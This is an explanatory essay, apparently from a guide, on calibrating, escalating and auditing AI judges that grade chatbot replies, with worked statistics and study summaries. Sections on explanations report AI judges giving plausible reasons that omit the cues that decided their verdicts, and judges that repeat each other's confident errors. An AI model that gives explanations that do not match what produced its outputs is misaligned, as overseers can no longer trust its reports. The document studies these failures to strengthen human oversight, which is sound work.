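Suppose a judge fails the reply "see a doctor if it gets worse" and explains that the user can't tell what counts as worse. A physician has approved the rule against such unclear conditions, and the explanation supports the verdict. The judge may still have failed the reply because it was short, in which case it would also fail a short reply with a clear condition.

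### What an expert can read after calibration

How much an expert can inspect depends on what the developer changed to calibrate the judge:

| What changed | What a physician can read | What she can dispute | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rubric | Every criterion and rule | Any rule | How strictly the judge applies each rule |
| Guidelines and past cases | The guidelines, the stored cases and the comments on them | A guideline or a past grade | How much each case influenced a new grade |
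| A numerical correction | The formula | The corrected scores | Why the judge's own scores were wrong |
| The model's weights | The graded cases used in training | Individual training grades | What the model learned from them |

A revised rubric is the easiest to dispute, because a physician can point to the exact rule she rejects. Disputing it gets harder as more rules are added, because two rules may conflict only when both apply to the same reply.

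A physician can read a list of guidelines in a few minutes, but not several hundred stored cases. The developer should therefore record which cases the system retrieved for each grade. She might then see that the judge had compared a reply about a baby's fever with a case about an adult's.

Readers can see exactly how a numerical correction changes a grade, but they learn little about why the grade needed correcting. The formula in the earlier example turned a 4 into a 2.3. A physician can say that 2.3 is too low for a particular reply, but she can't tell from the formula which misreading led the judge to grade too generously.

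An expert can check a retrained model's training grades and test it on new replies, but it has no written rule for her to strike out. The model may still grade well. In *Dean of LLM Tutors*, a fine-tuned judge agreed best with human reviewers. A developer may therefore have to give up some agreement to get a judge whose rules experts can dispute.

### When the explanation contradicts the verdict

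A judge can also apply a readable rule correctly in its explanation and still return the wrong verdict. Han and Kim found an example while checking their judges before the main experiment. One HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. The judge has to check two steps, each ending "If yes, fail", and mark the criterion as met if both steps pass.

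In Han and Kim's made-up test case, a user mentions that a clinic's directory lists Desk Azure for collecting a printed visit summary, and asks where to collect it. The bad response asks the user to name the desk and the document instead of answering. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response asks follow-up questions and should fail. But it marked the criterion as met, adding that this meant the response "fails the rubric requirement". It seems to have taken "met" to mean that the fault was present. GPT-6 Luna also passed the response but gave no explanation, so we can't tell whether it made the same mistake.

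Without Haiku's explanation, a developer might think the judge had missed the follow-up questions and add examples of them to the prompt. That wouldn't help, because the judge had already found the questions. A better fix would be to reword the criterion as "answers without asking for more information" and have the judge return "pass" or "fail" instead of "met". A second model could also infer a verdict from each explanation alone and flag cases where it differs from the recorded verdict.

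This was a single invented case, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often. Han and Kim say the explanation comes before the verdict, but the output they reproduce has the verdict first, so the actual order is unclear. If the verdict came first, the judge had already chosen "met" when it began to explain.

### When judge and expert have different reasons

An AI judge can reach the same verdict as an expert, and give an explanation that fits it, but have different reasons from the expert's. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, using chatbot answers to patients' questions. They had GPT-5 Mini compare the omissions identified by a judge and by clinicians' annotations in 8,725 cases where both rated an answer incomplete. The main concern was the same in 24.6% of cases, overlapped in 45.2% and was entirely different in 30.2%.

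In one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning against weights that could drop on the abdomen. According to the judge's explanation, the answer should say when to stop exercising and which conditions, such as preeclampsia, make lifting unsafe. A developer who improved the chatbot by following the judge's explanations would have left out the clinician's warning.

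Better judges might score higher than 24.6%. Shown one complete and one incomplete answer, the judges in this study could tell which was which only 49% to 66% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. Judges this weak often match the clinician's verdict by luck, so we should expect their reasons to differ. GPT-5 Mini, which compared the explanations, was also one of the judges, and it had only a few hand-labelled examples to follow. But the comparison was generous in one respect, because a judge that named the omission the clinician identified got full credit however many others it listed.

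Developers can run the same check if experts write a reason for each held-out grade. Ofqual's warning about markers who are right for the wrong reasons is a good argument for asking experts to do this.

### Testing whether the stated reason produced the grade

Even an explanation an expert would endorse may not describe what produced the grade, because a language model can write a plausible reason for a verdict it reached in some other way. An intervention test checks this by changing one thing and keeping everything else the same. The developer first writes down what should happen to the grade if the stated reason is the real one.

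For the reply "see a doctor if it gets worse", which the judge failed because the user can't recognise the condition, the tests could be:

| Change | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|
| Replace the condition with "if your temperature passes 39°C" | The reply passes |
| Replace it with "if the problem becomes any worse" | The reply still fails |
| Reverse the criterion, so that a reply passes only if it gives no recognisable condition | The original reply passes |
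| Remove the criterion from a rubric that produces one overall score | The score rises |

The second change is a control. It alters about as many words as the first but leaves the condition vague, so it shows how often any edit at all changes the grade. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), which tests whether notes in a prompt sway a judge, uses a similar control, a placebo text of the same length.

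Suppose the developer tests 40 replies that the judge failed for this reason. Adding a clear condition turns 30 of them into passes (75%), and the control turns 4 into passes (10%), so the clear condition raised the pass rate by about 65 percentage points more than the control did. Something other than the stated reason may have caused the 10 remaining failures. The developer should grade each version several times, because verdicts can change between runs even without an edit.

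An explanation may be accurate even if correcting the fault it names doesn't change the grade. The reply may have two faults that are each enough to fail it, such as a vague condition and advice to wait a week first, so it still fails when only one is corrected. The developer can correct both together, check that the reply passes, and then put each fault back separately to see whether the reply fails.

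A change in the grade is not conclusive either. The judge may have responded to the presence of a number, in which case it would still fail "if you vomit blood". Trying several recognisable conditions helps to rule this out. But the test only shows which details affect the grade, not whether the model's internal computation followed the steps in its explanation.

### Reversing responses and criteria in HealthBench

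Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran intervention tests on a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 493 HealthBench criteria, another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one response that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge graded the two separately:

| Verdicts on the two responses | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the good one, failed the bad one | 186 | 37.7% |
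| Failed the good one, passed the bad one | 88 | 17.8% |
| Passed both | 107 | 21.7% |
| Failed both | 112 | 22.7% |

Grading each response by coin toss would put about 25% of pairs in each row. The judge did better, but it graded only about 60% of individual responses correctly. Any reasons such a judge gave could explain few of its grades. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand, though some responses may still not have differed as intended. The result is a reason for caution about small, older judges, but it is weak evidence about current frontier models.

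Bagaria and colleagues also kept the response fixed and reversed the criterion, which should have reversed the judge's verdict. It did so for 16.8% of responses from Google's Gemma and 32.2% of those from Meta's Llama. The judge usually failed the response on both versions of the criterion (82.4% for Gemma and 64.7% for Llama).

A judge that fails a reply on both versions of a criterion contradicts itself only if the versions are exact opposites. "Tells the user when to seek care" and "does not tell the user when to seek care" are exact opposites, so every reply meets one of them. But if the reversed criterion is "tells the user to avoid medical care", a reply that never mentions care meets neither version, and the judge is right to fail it on both. Mistral-7B also wrote the reversed criteria. If many of them were not exact opposites, the test makes the judge look worse than it is.

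In another experiment, they trained a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to predict the judge's verdicts from the wording of the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy, which gives passes and fails equal weight, was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A failing verdict was more likely when the criterion was longer or contained words such as "fail" and "not".

This could mean that wording affects scores, and Han and Kim cite the study as showing that it can. But some criteria are harder to meet than others. A chatbot is more likely to miss "names the correct initial dose" than "gives general advice". Similarly, someone who saw only the questions on an exam could predict which ones most students would get wrong. Bagaria and colleagues accept that difficulty could explain the pattern and don't claim to have shown a cause. To test the effect of wording directly,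 researchers could reword each criterion without changing its meaning and grade the same responses again, as Roy and colleagues did when they checked their rubrics' reliability.

### Influences that explanations leave out

Some influences on a grade never appear in the judge's explanation. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), AI judges compared two responses with invented labels. One was labelled new (2025) and the other old (1950), and the researchers then swapped the labels. The responses stayed the same, so a consistent shift in the verdicts must come from the labels. The judges favoured responses labelled new. They also preferred responses labelled human-written to those labelled AI-written, and liked those labelled as being of unknown origin least. None of their explanations mentioned the labels.

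*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses the same two measures, which a developer could adopt:

verdict shift rate = verdicts that change when the labels are swapped / all verdicts

cue acknowledgment rate = explanations that mention the label / all explanations

Suppose 12 of 100 verdicts change when the labels change, and no explanation mentions the labels. Leaving aside random changes between runs, the explanations for those 12 verdicts omit something that decided the outcome. The other 88 explanations may be accurate, because the labels didn't affect those verdicts. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) uses the term "rationalization bias" for cases where a judge's verdicts and explanations both follow such cues instead of the text.

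An expert's opinion can also sway a judge. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, a note asserting that the work had a particular fault swayed the judge far more than a note asking it to check for that fault. The effect was largest when the note was attributed to a domain expert, and notes with the word "definitely" swayed the judge more than notes with "might". On four of five datasets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did.

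Judges that retrieve past cases may have this problem, since their prompts include experts' opinions by design. A physician's comment that an earlier reply was "definitely unsafe" might lead the judge to fail a new reply that has no such fault. The study's notes were about the work being graded, not earlier cases, so a developer would have to test this separately, for example by removing the comment and grading the reply again.

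### What a judge notices and what it values

An explanation usually lists what the judge noticed but not how much each point counted. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *JudgeProfile*. They asked 21 judges which response was better in 50,013 pairs, and which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail. They call the attribute comparisons "perception" and the importance of each attribute "prioritization".

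To estimate a judge's priorities, they find the weights that best predict its overall choices from its attribute comparisons:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …))

Each d is +1 if A has more of an attribute and −1 if B does, each w is that attribute's weight, and b is any general leaning towards A. Suppose b is 0, reply A about a stomach ache is more specific, and reply B is shorter. A judge with a weight of 2 on specificity and 1 on brevity gets 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, so it chooses A 73% of the time. A judge with the weights swapped gets −1 and chooses A 27% of the time. The two judges would usually disagree even though they noticed the same things.

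Cao and colleagues found that when two judges preferred different responses, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which was better, although all 19 found the same plan more specific. But judges who preferred different responses agreed only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate, and 66.0% on which had the correct final answer. The comparison excluded cases in which a judge's answer depended on the order of the responses, and this probably raised the agreement rates.

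The weights give experts something new to inspect and dispute. A physician who learned that a judge gave more weight to brevity than to specificity could object without reading any of its explanations. But the weights are only a rough guide. They predict about 82% of a judge's choices, and when attributes overlap, as clarity and readability do, the importance of one can show up in the weight of the other. Cao and colleagues also point out that the weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation.

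Changing the weights can also steer a judge. The researchers kept each judge's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to reference labels from people, AI models or benchmarks. Average agreement with the labels on held-out pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting beat fine-tuning on all four judges tested, but with all the training data, fine-tuning did better on three of them.

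They also compared reweighting with a rubric that listed the same six attributes. Reweighting produced better agreement with the labels for three judges and nearly equal agreement for the fourth. With the smallest judge, Qwen3.5-4B, the rubric raised agreement but moved the judge's weights further from those that best fitted the labels, so a judge can agree more often with a standard without weighting the attributes as the standard does.

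In a reweighted judge, a formula calculates the final choice from the weights. The weights therefore show how much specificity counted, but not why the model thought reply A was more specific. The method also requires many requests to the judge. Comparing 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 requests for every pair of responses.

### Why experts may accept an explanation but reject the score

*Judging the Judges* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that experts accepted AI judges' explanations more often than their scores. Three models graded 12 school science units on nine criteria, giving each a score from 0 to 3, an explanation and a suggestion. Two science education experts then accepted or rejected each part. On average, they accepted 69.6% of the scores and 86.1% of the explanations.

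Nearly all of the gap came from one model:

| Model | Average score given | Scores accepted | Explanations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.18 | 37.0% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.96 | 87.1% | 92.1% |

Without Claude, the experts accepted 85.7% of scores and 88.4% of explanations. They seem to have agreed with many of Claude's observations but found its scores too harsh. Claude and Gemini made compatible observations about a lesson in which pupils designed insulation to keep water warm, but scored it differently. Claude gave it a 1 because it didn't require pupils to explain why their designs worked, while Gemini gave it a 3 because pupils analysed real temperature data and revised their models.

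Reviewing an AI judge's explanation separately from its score helps with calibration. If an expert accepts the explanation but rejects the score, the judge probably needs a different threshold or a numerical correction. If the expert rejects the explanation, the judge may have misread the criterion or the work.

The high acceptance of Gemini's scores is weak evidence that it grades well. All 12 units came from programmes already recognised for their quality, so a judge that gave almost everything a 3 would look accurate. Agreement among the experts was also limited, with a kappa between 0.29 and 0.49 depending on the subject.

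The study also does not show whether the explanations influenced the experts. They reviewed scores and explanations together, so a convincing explanation could have made them more willing to accept a doubtful score. Testing this would require a second group of experts who saw only the scores.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

*iRULER* comes closer to such a comparison. In one experiment, 48 students in three groups of 16 revised essays with feedback from GPT-4.1. One group got an overall score and a general comment, and another got a rubric with a score for each criterion. The iRULER group got the same rubric and scores, and could also click to see why a criterion got its score, why the score wasn't higher, and how to raise it. In a second experiment, 36 people designed rubrics with the same three kinds of help.

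Participants rated how correct the feedback was on a scale from −3 to +3:

| | General comment | Rubric and scores | iRULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revising essays | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Designing rubrics | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The difference between iRULER and the plain rubric was statistically significant only for designing rubrics. It still deserves attention because both groups received scores from the same model and rubric. People apparently thought the feedback was more correct when it came with explanations, even though the scoring method was no more accurate. But they were rating the suggestions as well as the scores, and iRULER's suggestions may have been better.

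The essays in the iRULER group improved the most, but GPT-4.1 both gave the feedback and scored the essays, so some of the improvement may only reflect that model's preferences. To check the scores, two writing tutors graded 96 of the essays without knowing which feedback the students had received. The judge's total scores agreed closely with theirs, with the quadratic weighted kappa of 0.88 reported earlier. Agreement on individual criteria was lower, from 0.53 for content to 0.73 for language use. Since iRULER explains each criterion separately, users were reading explanations of scores that were less reliable than the total. The tutors didn't assess the explanations themselves.

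Some evidence suggests that explanations help people understand a standard. Students who had used iRULER improved more than the other groups when they later revised an essay without help, although GPT-4.1 scored these essays too. In a smaller trial, one of six participants noticed from the judge's edits that it was correcting grammar under "organization", and decided to narrow that criterion. Explanations and suggestions should expose misreadings like this one, which a score alone would have hidden.

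Explanations probably make some mistakes easier to catch and others harder. If a judge passes a reply "because it names a temperature" and the reply names none, a physician will see the error at once. If the judge passes a reply that says "see a doctor if it gets worse" because "worsening symptoms are a clear sign to seek care", the explanation sounds reasonable, and a physician who would have failed the reply on her own may accept the pass. In Schroeder and colleagues' anchoring experiment, suggested answers shifted people's decisions even without a supporting argument.

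Measuring how often people accept a judge's grades doesn't separate these effects. Suppose 80 of 100 grades are correct and a physician accepts 86. She may have accepted all 80 correct grades and 6 wrong ones, or 68 correct grades and 18 wrong ones. A proper test would include known mistakes, show the explanations to only half of the physicians, and count separately how many wrong grades each group accepted and how many correct grades it rejected. The mistakes should include factual errors and also misjudged thresholds, which a plausible explanation is most likely to hide.

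## Deciding which grades to leave to the judge

A physician who reviews every grade saves little time and may still accept a mistake because the judge's explanation is plausible, but if she reviews none, the judge's mistakes go uncorrected. Escalation is a compromise in which the judge grades every case, the system calculates a confidence score for each grade, and an expert takes over the cases with scores below a threshold. The developer sets the threshold after calibration, because changing the rubric or the examples also changes the judge's confidence.

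*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) shows how to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. The paper's judges pick the better of two texts, but the same steps work for pass-fail grades.

### Estimating confidence

A developer can ask the judge how confident it is, or use the probability that the model assigns to its verdict. Jung and colleagues found that both figures were too high. On one set of chatbot answers, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people 72% of the time, but its confidence differed from its actual rate of agreement by about 22 percentage points on average.

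Their alternative, called simulated annotators, puts a few examples of one person's choices in the prompt and asks the model to predict that person's verdict. The system repeats this with examples from several people, averages the probabilities and takes the larger average as its confidence:

confidence = the larger of average p(pass) and average p(fail)

Suppose the judge is run with five prompts, each containing a different physician's grades, and its probabilities that the reply "see a doctor if it gets worse" passes are 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30. The average is 0.63, so the judge passes the reply with a confidence of 0.63. If the threshold for keeping the judge's grade is 0.90, a physician grades the reply instead.

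With five simulated annotators, the average gap between GPT-4 Turbo's confidence and its agreement with people fell from about 22 points to 9.5. Much of that improvement may come from averaging over several different prompts. Most of it doesn't seem to come from imitating real people, because the gap was still only 11.3 points when random choices replaced those in the examples.

### Setting the threshold

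To set the threshold, the developer needs cases that experts have graded and that played no part in calibrating the judge. Suppose physicians have graded 300 such replies, and the developer wants the judge's accepted grades to agree with theirs at least 90% of the time. The developer lists some thresholds in advance and tests them from the highest down:

| Threshold | Replies at or above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound (95%) | Supports 90% agreement |
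|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 7.7% | Yes |
| 0.90 | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 8.3% | Yes |
| 0.85 | 260 | 20 | 7.7% | 11.0% | No |

The upper bound accounts for chance in which grades were sampled. At a threshold of 0.90, physicians disagreed with 10 of 200 grades (5%), but the true rate could be higher. If it were 8.3%, a sample of 200 would contain 10 or fewer disagreements about 5% of the time. Higher rates would make so few disagreements even less likely, so 8.3% is the one-sided 95% upper bound.

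The upper bound of 8.3% disagreement supports a promise of 90% agreement, which allows up to 10% disagreement, but not a promise of 95%, which allows only 5%. This is true even though the observed agreement is exactly 95%. Supporting a 95% promise would require no more than 4 disagreements in 200.

At 0.85 the bound exceeds 10%, so the developer stops and uses 0.90. The judge then grades two-thirds of the replies, and physicians grade the rest.

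The order of testing matters because each test has up to a 5% chance of approving a threshold that is too low. If a developer ran ten independent tests on bad thresholds and kept any that passed, the chance of at least one false approval could reach 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tests on overlapping sets of replies are not independent, so the chance would be lower, but still above 5%. Testing in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure keeps the risk to at most 5%, because the developer can't keep testing until a bad threshold passes by chance.

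A developer who wants to test thresholds in any order can divide the 5% by the number of tests. With ten tests, each may have at most a 0.5% chance of a false approval. Finding 10 disagreements in a sample of 200 supported a 90% promise above, but it would not be enough here, because a sample that size would contain 10 or fewer disagreements 0.8% of the time if the true disagreement rate were 10%.

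### What the guarantee covers

Jung and colleagues used 500 human-labelled cases to choose a threshold, and accepted a 10% risk of choosing a bad one. Their method therefore guarantees that, for at least 90% of randomly drawn calibration sets, the judge will meet the target agreement on cases above the chosen threshold.

The method assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. It also treats the human labels as the standard. In the paper, those labels came from ordinary annotators, so a developer who wants agreement with physicians has to set the threshold using physicians' grades.

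The guarantee applies to the average over all accepted grades. Suppose 5% of the accepted replies concern emergencies, and the judge agrees with physicians on 60% of those and 97% of the others. Overall agreement is about 95%, even though the judge grades poorly where mistakes matter most. A developer can set a separate threshold for emergencies, but only with enough graded emergency cases to calculate a separate bound.

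In the experiments, a cheap model judged first and passed uncertain cases to stronger models. If the last model was also unsure, the system gave no verdict. In practice, an expert could grade those cases. The researchers repeated each test on 1,000 random splits of the data. On pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the system accepted 56% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of runs. When GPT-4 Turbo was the only judge and the threshold was based on the observed disagreement rate instead of an upper bound on it, the system accepted 58% of cases but met the target in only 47.5% of runs.

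The accepted cases also tended to be easier for people. On chatbot conversations, an average of 90% of annotators sided with the majority on accepted cases, compared with 82% on those the system declined to judge. Experts will therefore receive many of the cases people disagree on, and one expert's grade may not be enough to resolve them.

A stricter target leaves more cases to experts. In a test where the calibration cases and the new cases came from different chatbots, the system accepted 72% of cases at a target of 80% agreement, 55% at 85%, and 32% at 90%. It still met each target in more than 90% of runs, which is encouraging for developers who replace their chatbot. But both groups of chatbots answered the same kind of user, so the test provides little evidence about how the system would perform on a new subject.

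Later results were less reassuring. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) reran the method with newer judges at a target of 85%. It met the target in 37% to 91% of runs, depending on the dataset and judges, instead of the promised 90%. They attribute such failures to confidence scores that don't rise steadily with human agreement. They trained a small network to rank cases by how likely people are to agree with the judge. This improved all eight results, but six were still below 90%.

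An uneven relationship between confidence and agreement should not invalidate the guarantee by itself. When the developer tests thresholds in a fixed order, the unevenness should only make the test stop early and send more cases to experts. Noise in the test data may explain part of the shortfall, but the study doesn't separate the possible causes. A developer should check the chosen threshold on fresh expert-graded cases before relying on it.

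A judge's confidence also becomes a weaker predictor of human agreement when the judge has more options. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a higher confidence threshold came with lower human agreement. When one judge chose the best of five summaries, this happened in 14% of comparisons between thresholds. With 20 summaries it happened in 34%, and a random order would give about 50%. Having the judge make a shortlist before choosing almost removed the problem. Pass-fail grades have only two options, but a developer who uses a ten-point scale should test whether the judge's confidence still predicts human agreement.

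### When the judge is confidently wrong

A judge never escalates the grades it gets wrong with high confidence. The Rwandan judges that missed demographic bias are a likely example, because a fault that a judge doesn't detect won't lower its confidence. Raising the threshold doesn't help if the judge grades such replies with a confidence of 0.99.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports what share of each judge's errors came with a confidence of at least 0.9. JEV is an inexpensive judge, and JudgeBench, like RewardBench, is a collection of responses with trusted labels:

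| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-6 | 41% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 68% |

If a developer sent experts every grade with confidence below 0.9 and the experts corrected every mistake they saw, about two-thirds of Gemini's errors on JudgeBench would remain. A judge's confident grades may still be reliable even if they include most of its errors, because a judge that is nearly always confident will make most of its errors while confident. Only 3.5% of GPT-6's confident verdicts on RewardBench and 2.0% on JudgeBench were wrong.

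A second AI judge is a weak check on these errors, because judges often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave language-model judges the cases behind 84 of Jev's most confident errors. They repeated the wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% expected from their usual habits. Human raters had disagreed about many of these cases, so some of the "errors" may be defensible. On HealthBench, the judges repeated 44% of another model's confident errors, compared with an expected 25%.

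Sometimes a judge is wrong about a whole criterion. Singh and colleagues scored how consistently a telecoms voice agent asked customers for confirmation before taking irreversible actions, such as cancelling a service. The human score was 0.99, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 gave about 0.2. Two other annotators gave much higher scores than the judges. The researchers suggest that the judges sometimes treated a transfer to a human agent as a failure to finish the task, although it was the safe thing to do. Experts should grade every case on a criterion like this until the developer has fixed the rubric and tested it again.

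### What a random audit costs

To catch the judge's confident mistakes, experts should also grade a random sample of the cases it graded confidently. They should grade these without seeing the judge's grades, and the sample should be mixed with escalated cases so that the experts can't tell which are which.

The sample size depends on how rare an error the developer wants to find. If an error affects a share p of confident grades, the chance of finding at least one example in n audited grades is:

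chance of finding it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows how many grades an expert must audit for a 95% chance. The cost uses the $9.17 per response that the earlier Rwandan study paid its doctors. The time uses the 10 to 15 conversations a day that evaluators managed in the voice-agent study by Singh and colleagues:

| Confident grades with the error | Grades to audit | Cost | Working days for one expert |
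|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about $540 | 4–6 |
| 1% | 299 | about $2,740 | 20–30 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about $27,500 | 200–300 |

These are rough estimates. Physicians cost more in many countries, but a short chatbot reply takes less time to grade than a voice conversation in which the evaluator must trace every recognition error. The cost depends on the sample size, so auditing 299 grades costs the same whether the judge has graded 10,000 replies or a million.

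A small audit can find common mistakes, but finding rare ones requires a much larger one. A developer can audit a larger share of the replies where a mistake would do the most harm, such as those about chest pain or babies. To estimate the overall error rate, the developer then has to weight each group's error rate by that group's share of all replies, because the audit overrepresents high-risk replies.

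When an audit finds a confident mistake, the developer can use the expert's reason to search the earlier confident grades for similar replies.

### MagicSchool's panels

A system can also send experts too many cases. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, dealt with this. Its AI judges check chatbot replies and teaching materials for faults, and analysts review the flagged cases to decide whether a product needs changing. A separate system handles urgent safety alerts.

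Over six months, the judges failed 140,000 of 2.5 million outputs. A second AI judge re-examined the failures and could not confirm 94% of them. The team then changed 21 evaluators, each of which checks for one kind of failure, such as excessive praise or a mathematical error.

Most of the evaluators now use a panel, which runs the same judge up to five times with the same rubric and flags an output only if every run fails it. The panel stops as soon as one run passes the output, so most outputs need only about one run. The team also chose a judge model for each evaluator and softened many of the rubrics. For example, a reply used to fail for flattery if it had three phrases of praise close together. Now it fails only if it has at least five and the praise crowds out the teaching.

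The team tested the changes on 2,482 invented requests, with replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| Precision (share of flags that were real failures) | 0.6% | 48.9% |

Analysts therefore have far fewer flags to read, and about half of them now point to a real problem. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the team used the same requests to choose the final settings and to report the results. It also checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules but all the later ones by hand. Softening a rubric also changes what counts as a failure, so part of the gain comes from checking for fewer problems.

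Rohlfs and colleagues think the rubric changes contributed most to the improvement, although they didn't test each change separately. The panels probably weren't the main cause. In an early test on three critical evaluators, using three runs instead of one reduced flags by about 40%, but five of the 21 final evaluators use a single run.

Requiring every run to fail an output also makes the panel more likely to miss a real failure. If each run independently has a 90% chance of catching a failure, a panel of five flags it 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. At 50% per run, that falls to 3%. The system records outputs that divide the panel but doesn't send them to the main review queue, whereas *Trust or Escalate* treats uncertainty as a reason not to accept the verdict. Rohlfs and colleagues say their rule suits a queue for product decisions but would not suit front-line moderation.

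To check for missed failures, the team wrote 570 severe cases, 12 to 79 per evaluator. The final evaluators caught all of them, while individual evaluators had caught between 73% and 100% before the changes. The team also used the cases to reject bad revisions, such as a version of the student-safety rubric that passed a reply answering a student's academic question but ignoring signs of distress.

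Catching every synthetic case doesn't show that the system catches every severe failure in real use. The set contains only failures that the team thought of, in their most obvious form. The team also removed cases that people considered borderline and cases on which people and AI judges disagreed. Removing the disagreements takes out the failures that an AI judge is most likely to miss, so a perfect score is less surprising than it looks. The numbers are also small, so an evaluator that catches 12 out of 12 could still have a true rate as low as about 74% on similar cases.

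A random audit of outputs that the panels passed would help fill this gap. MagicSchool stopped including real conversations in its test set because failures in them were too rare to be useful for comparing versions. That is a sensible reason to use synthetic cases for development, but only real outputs can reveal failures that nobody thought to invent. The company currently relies on user feedback to find those.

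### When to recalibrate

A threshold applies to one judge, one rubric and one kind of work, so a developer should test again if any of them changes. The judge can change even when the developer does nothing. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a single day, and the team had to investigate to find out that the products had not got worse. A developer can avoid this by using a fixed version of the model, where the vendor offers one, and by testing any new version on a stored set of expert-graded cases before switching.

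When a developer uses the judge for a new subject, language, user group or chatbot, experts need to grade a fresh sample, and the developer has to set the threshold again. When the criteria change, experts should first regrade the affected cases.

Falling agreement in audits can reveal changes that nobody planned. The developer should decide in advance what counts as a fall, because audit results vary by chance. Suppose experts audit 100 confident grades a month and normally disagree with 5% of them. If nothing has changed, 10 or more disagreements will occur in only about 3% of months, so 10 is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. If the disagreement rate doubles to 10%, the alarm has a 55% chance of going off each month and will usually go off within two months. A larger audit would find the problem sooner.

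Pass rates and escalation rates take no effort to monitor and can give an earlier warning than an audit. They can't replace an audit, because a judge can start making different mistakes while still passing the same share of replies.

### Records for an outside reviewer

Someone outside the company can check the process only if the developer keeps enough of it. The record should include:

- every version of the rubric, with the reason for each change and the person who approved it
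- the judge's exact model version, settings, prompt, examples and retrieved cases
- each expert's original grades and reasons, including disagreements, and whether the expert had seen the judge's grade
- which cases the developer used for calibration, for setting the threshold and for the final test
- every threshold tested, in order, with its results
- the judge's verdict, confidence and explanation for each case, and any later correction
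- how the developer drew each audit sample, and what the experts found

A reviewer can use the threshold results to recalculate the upper bound and check whether the developer stopped at the first failure. The list of cases shows whether the developer also used any test cases to calibrate the judge, and the dates show whether the developer chose the target before seeing the results.

MagicSchool provides part of such a record. It logs the judge's explanation for each verdict, and Rohlfs and colleagues published the settings and results for all 21 evaluators. They state that they had no held-out test set. But the company doesn't release its full rubrics, which it treats as trade secrets, and it withholds the severe cases, partly because some describe serious harm. Readers can therefore check the reported calculations but can't grade the cases themselves.

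A company with similar concerns could show the full record to an independent reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer could choose a random sample of the items the judge graded confidently, have experts from outside the company grade them, and compare how often the experts disagree with the judge to the rate the company reports.
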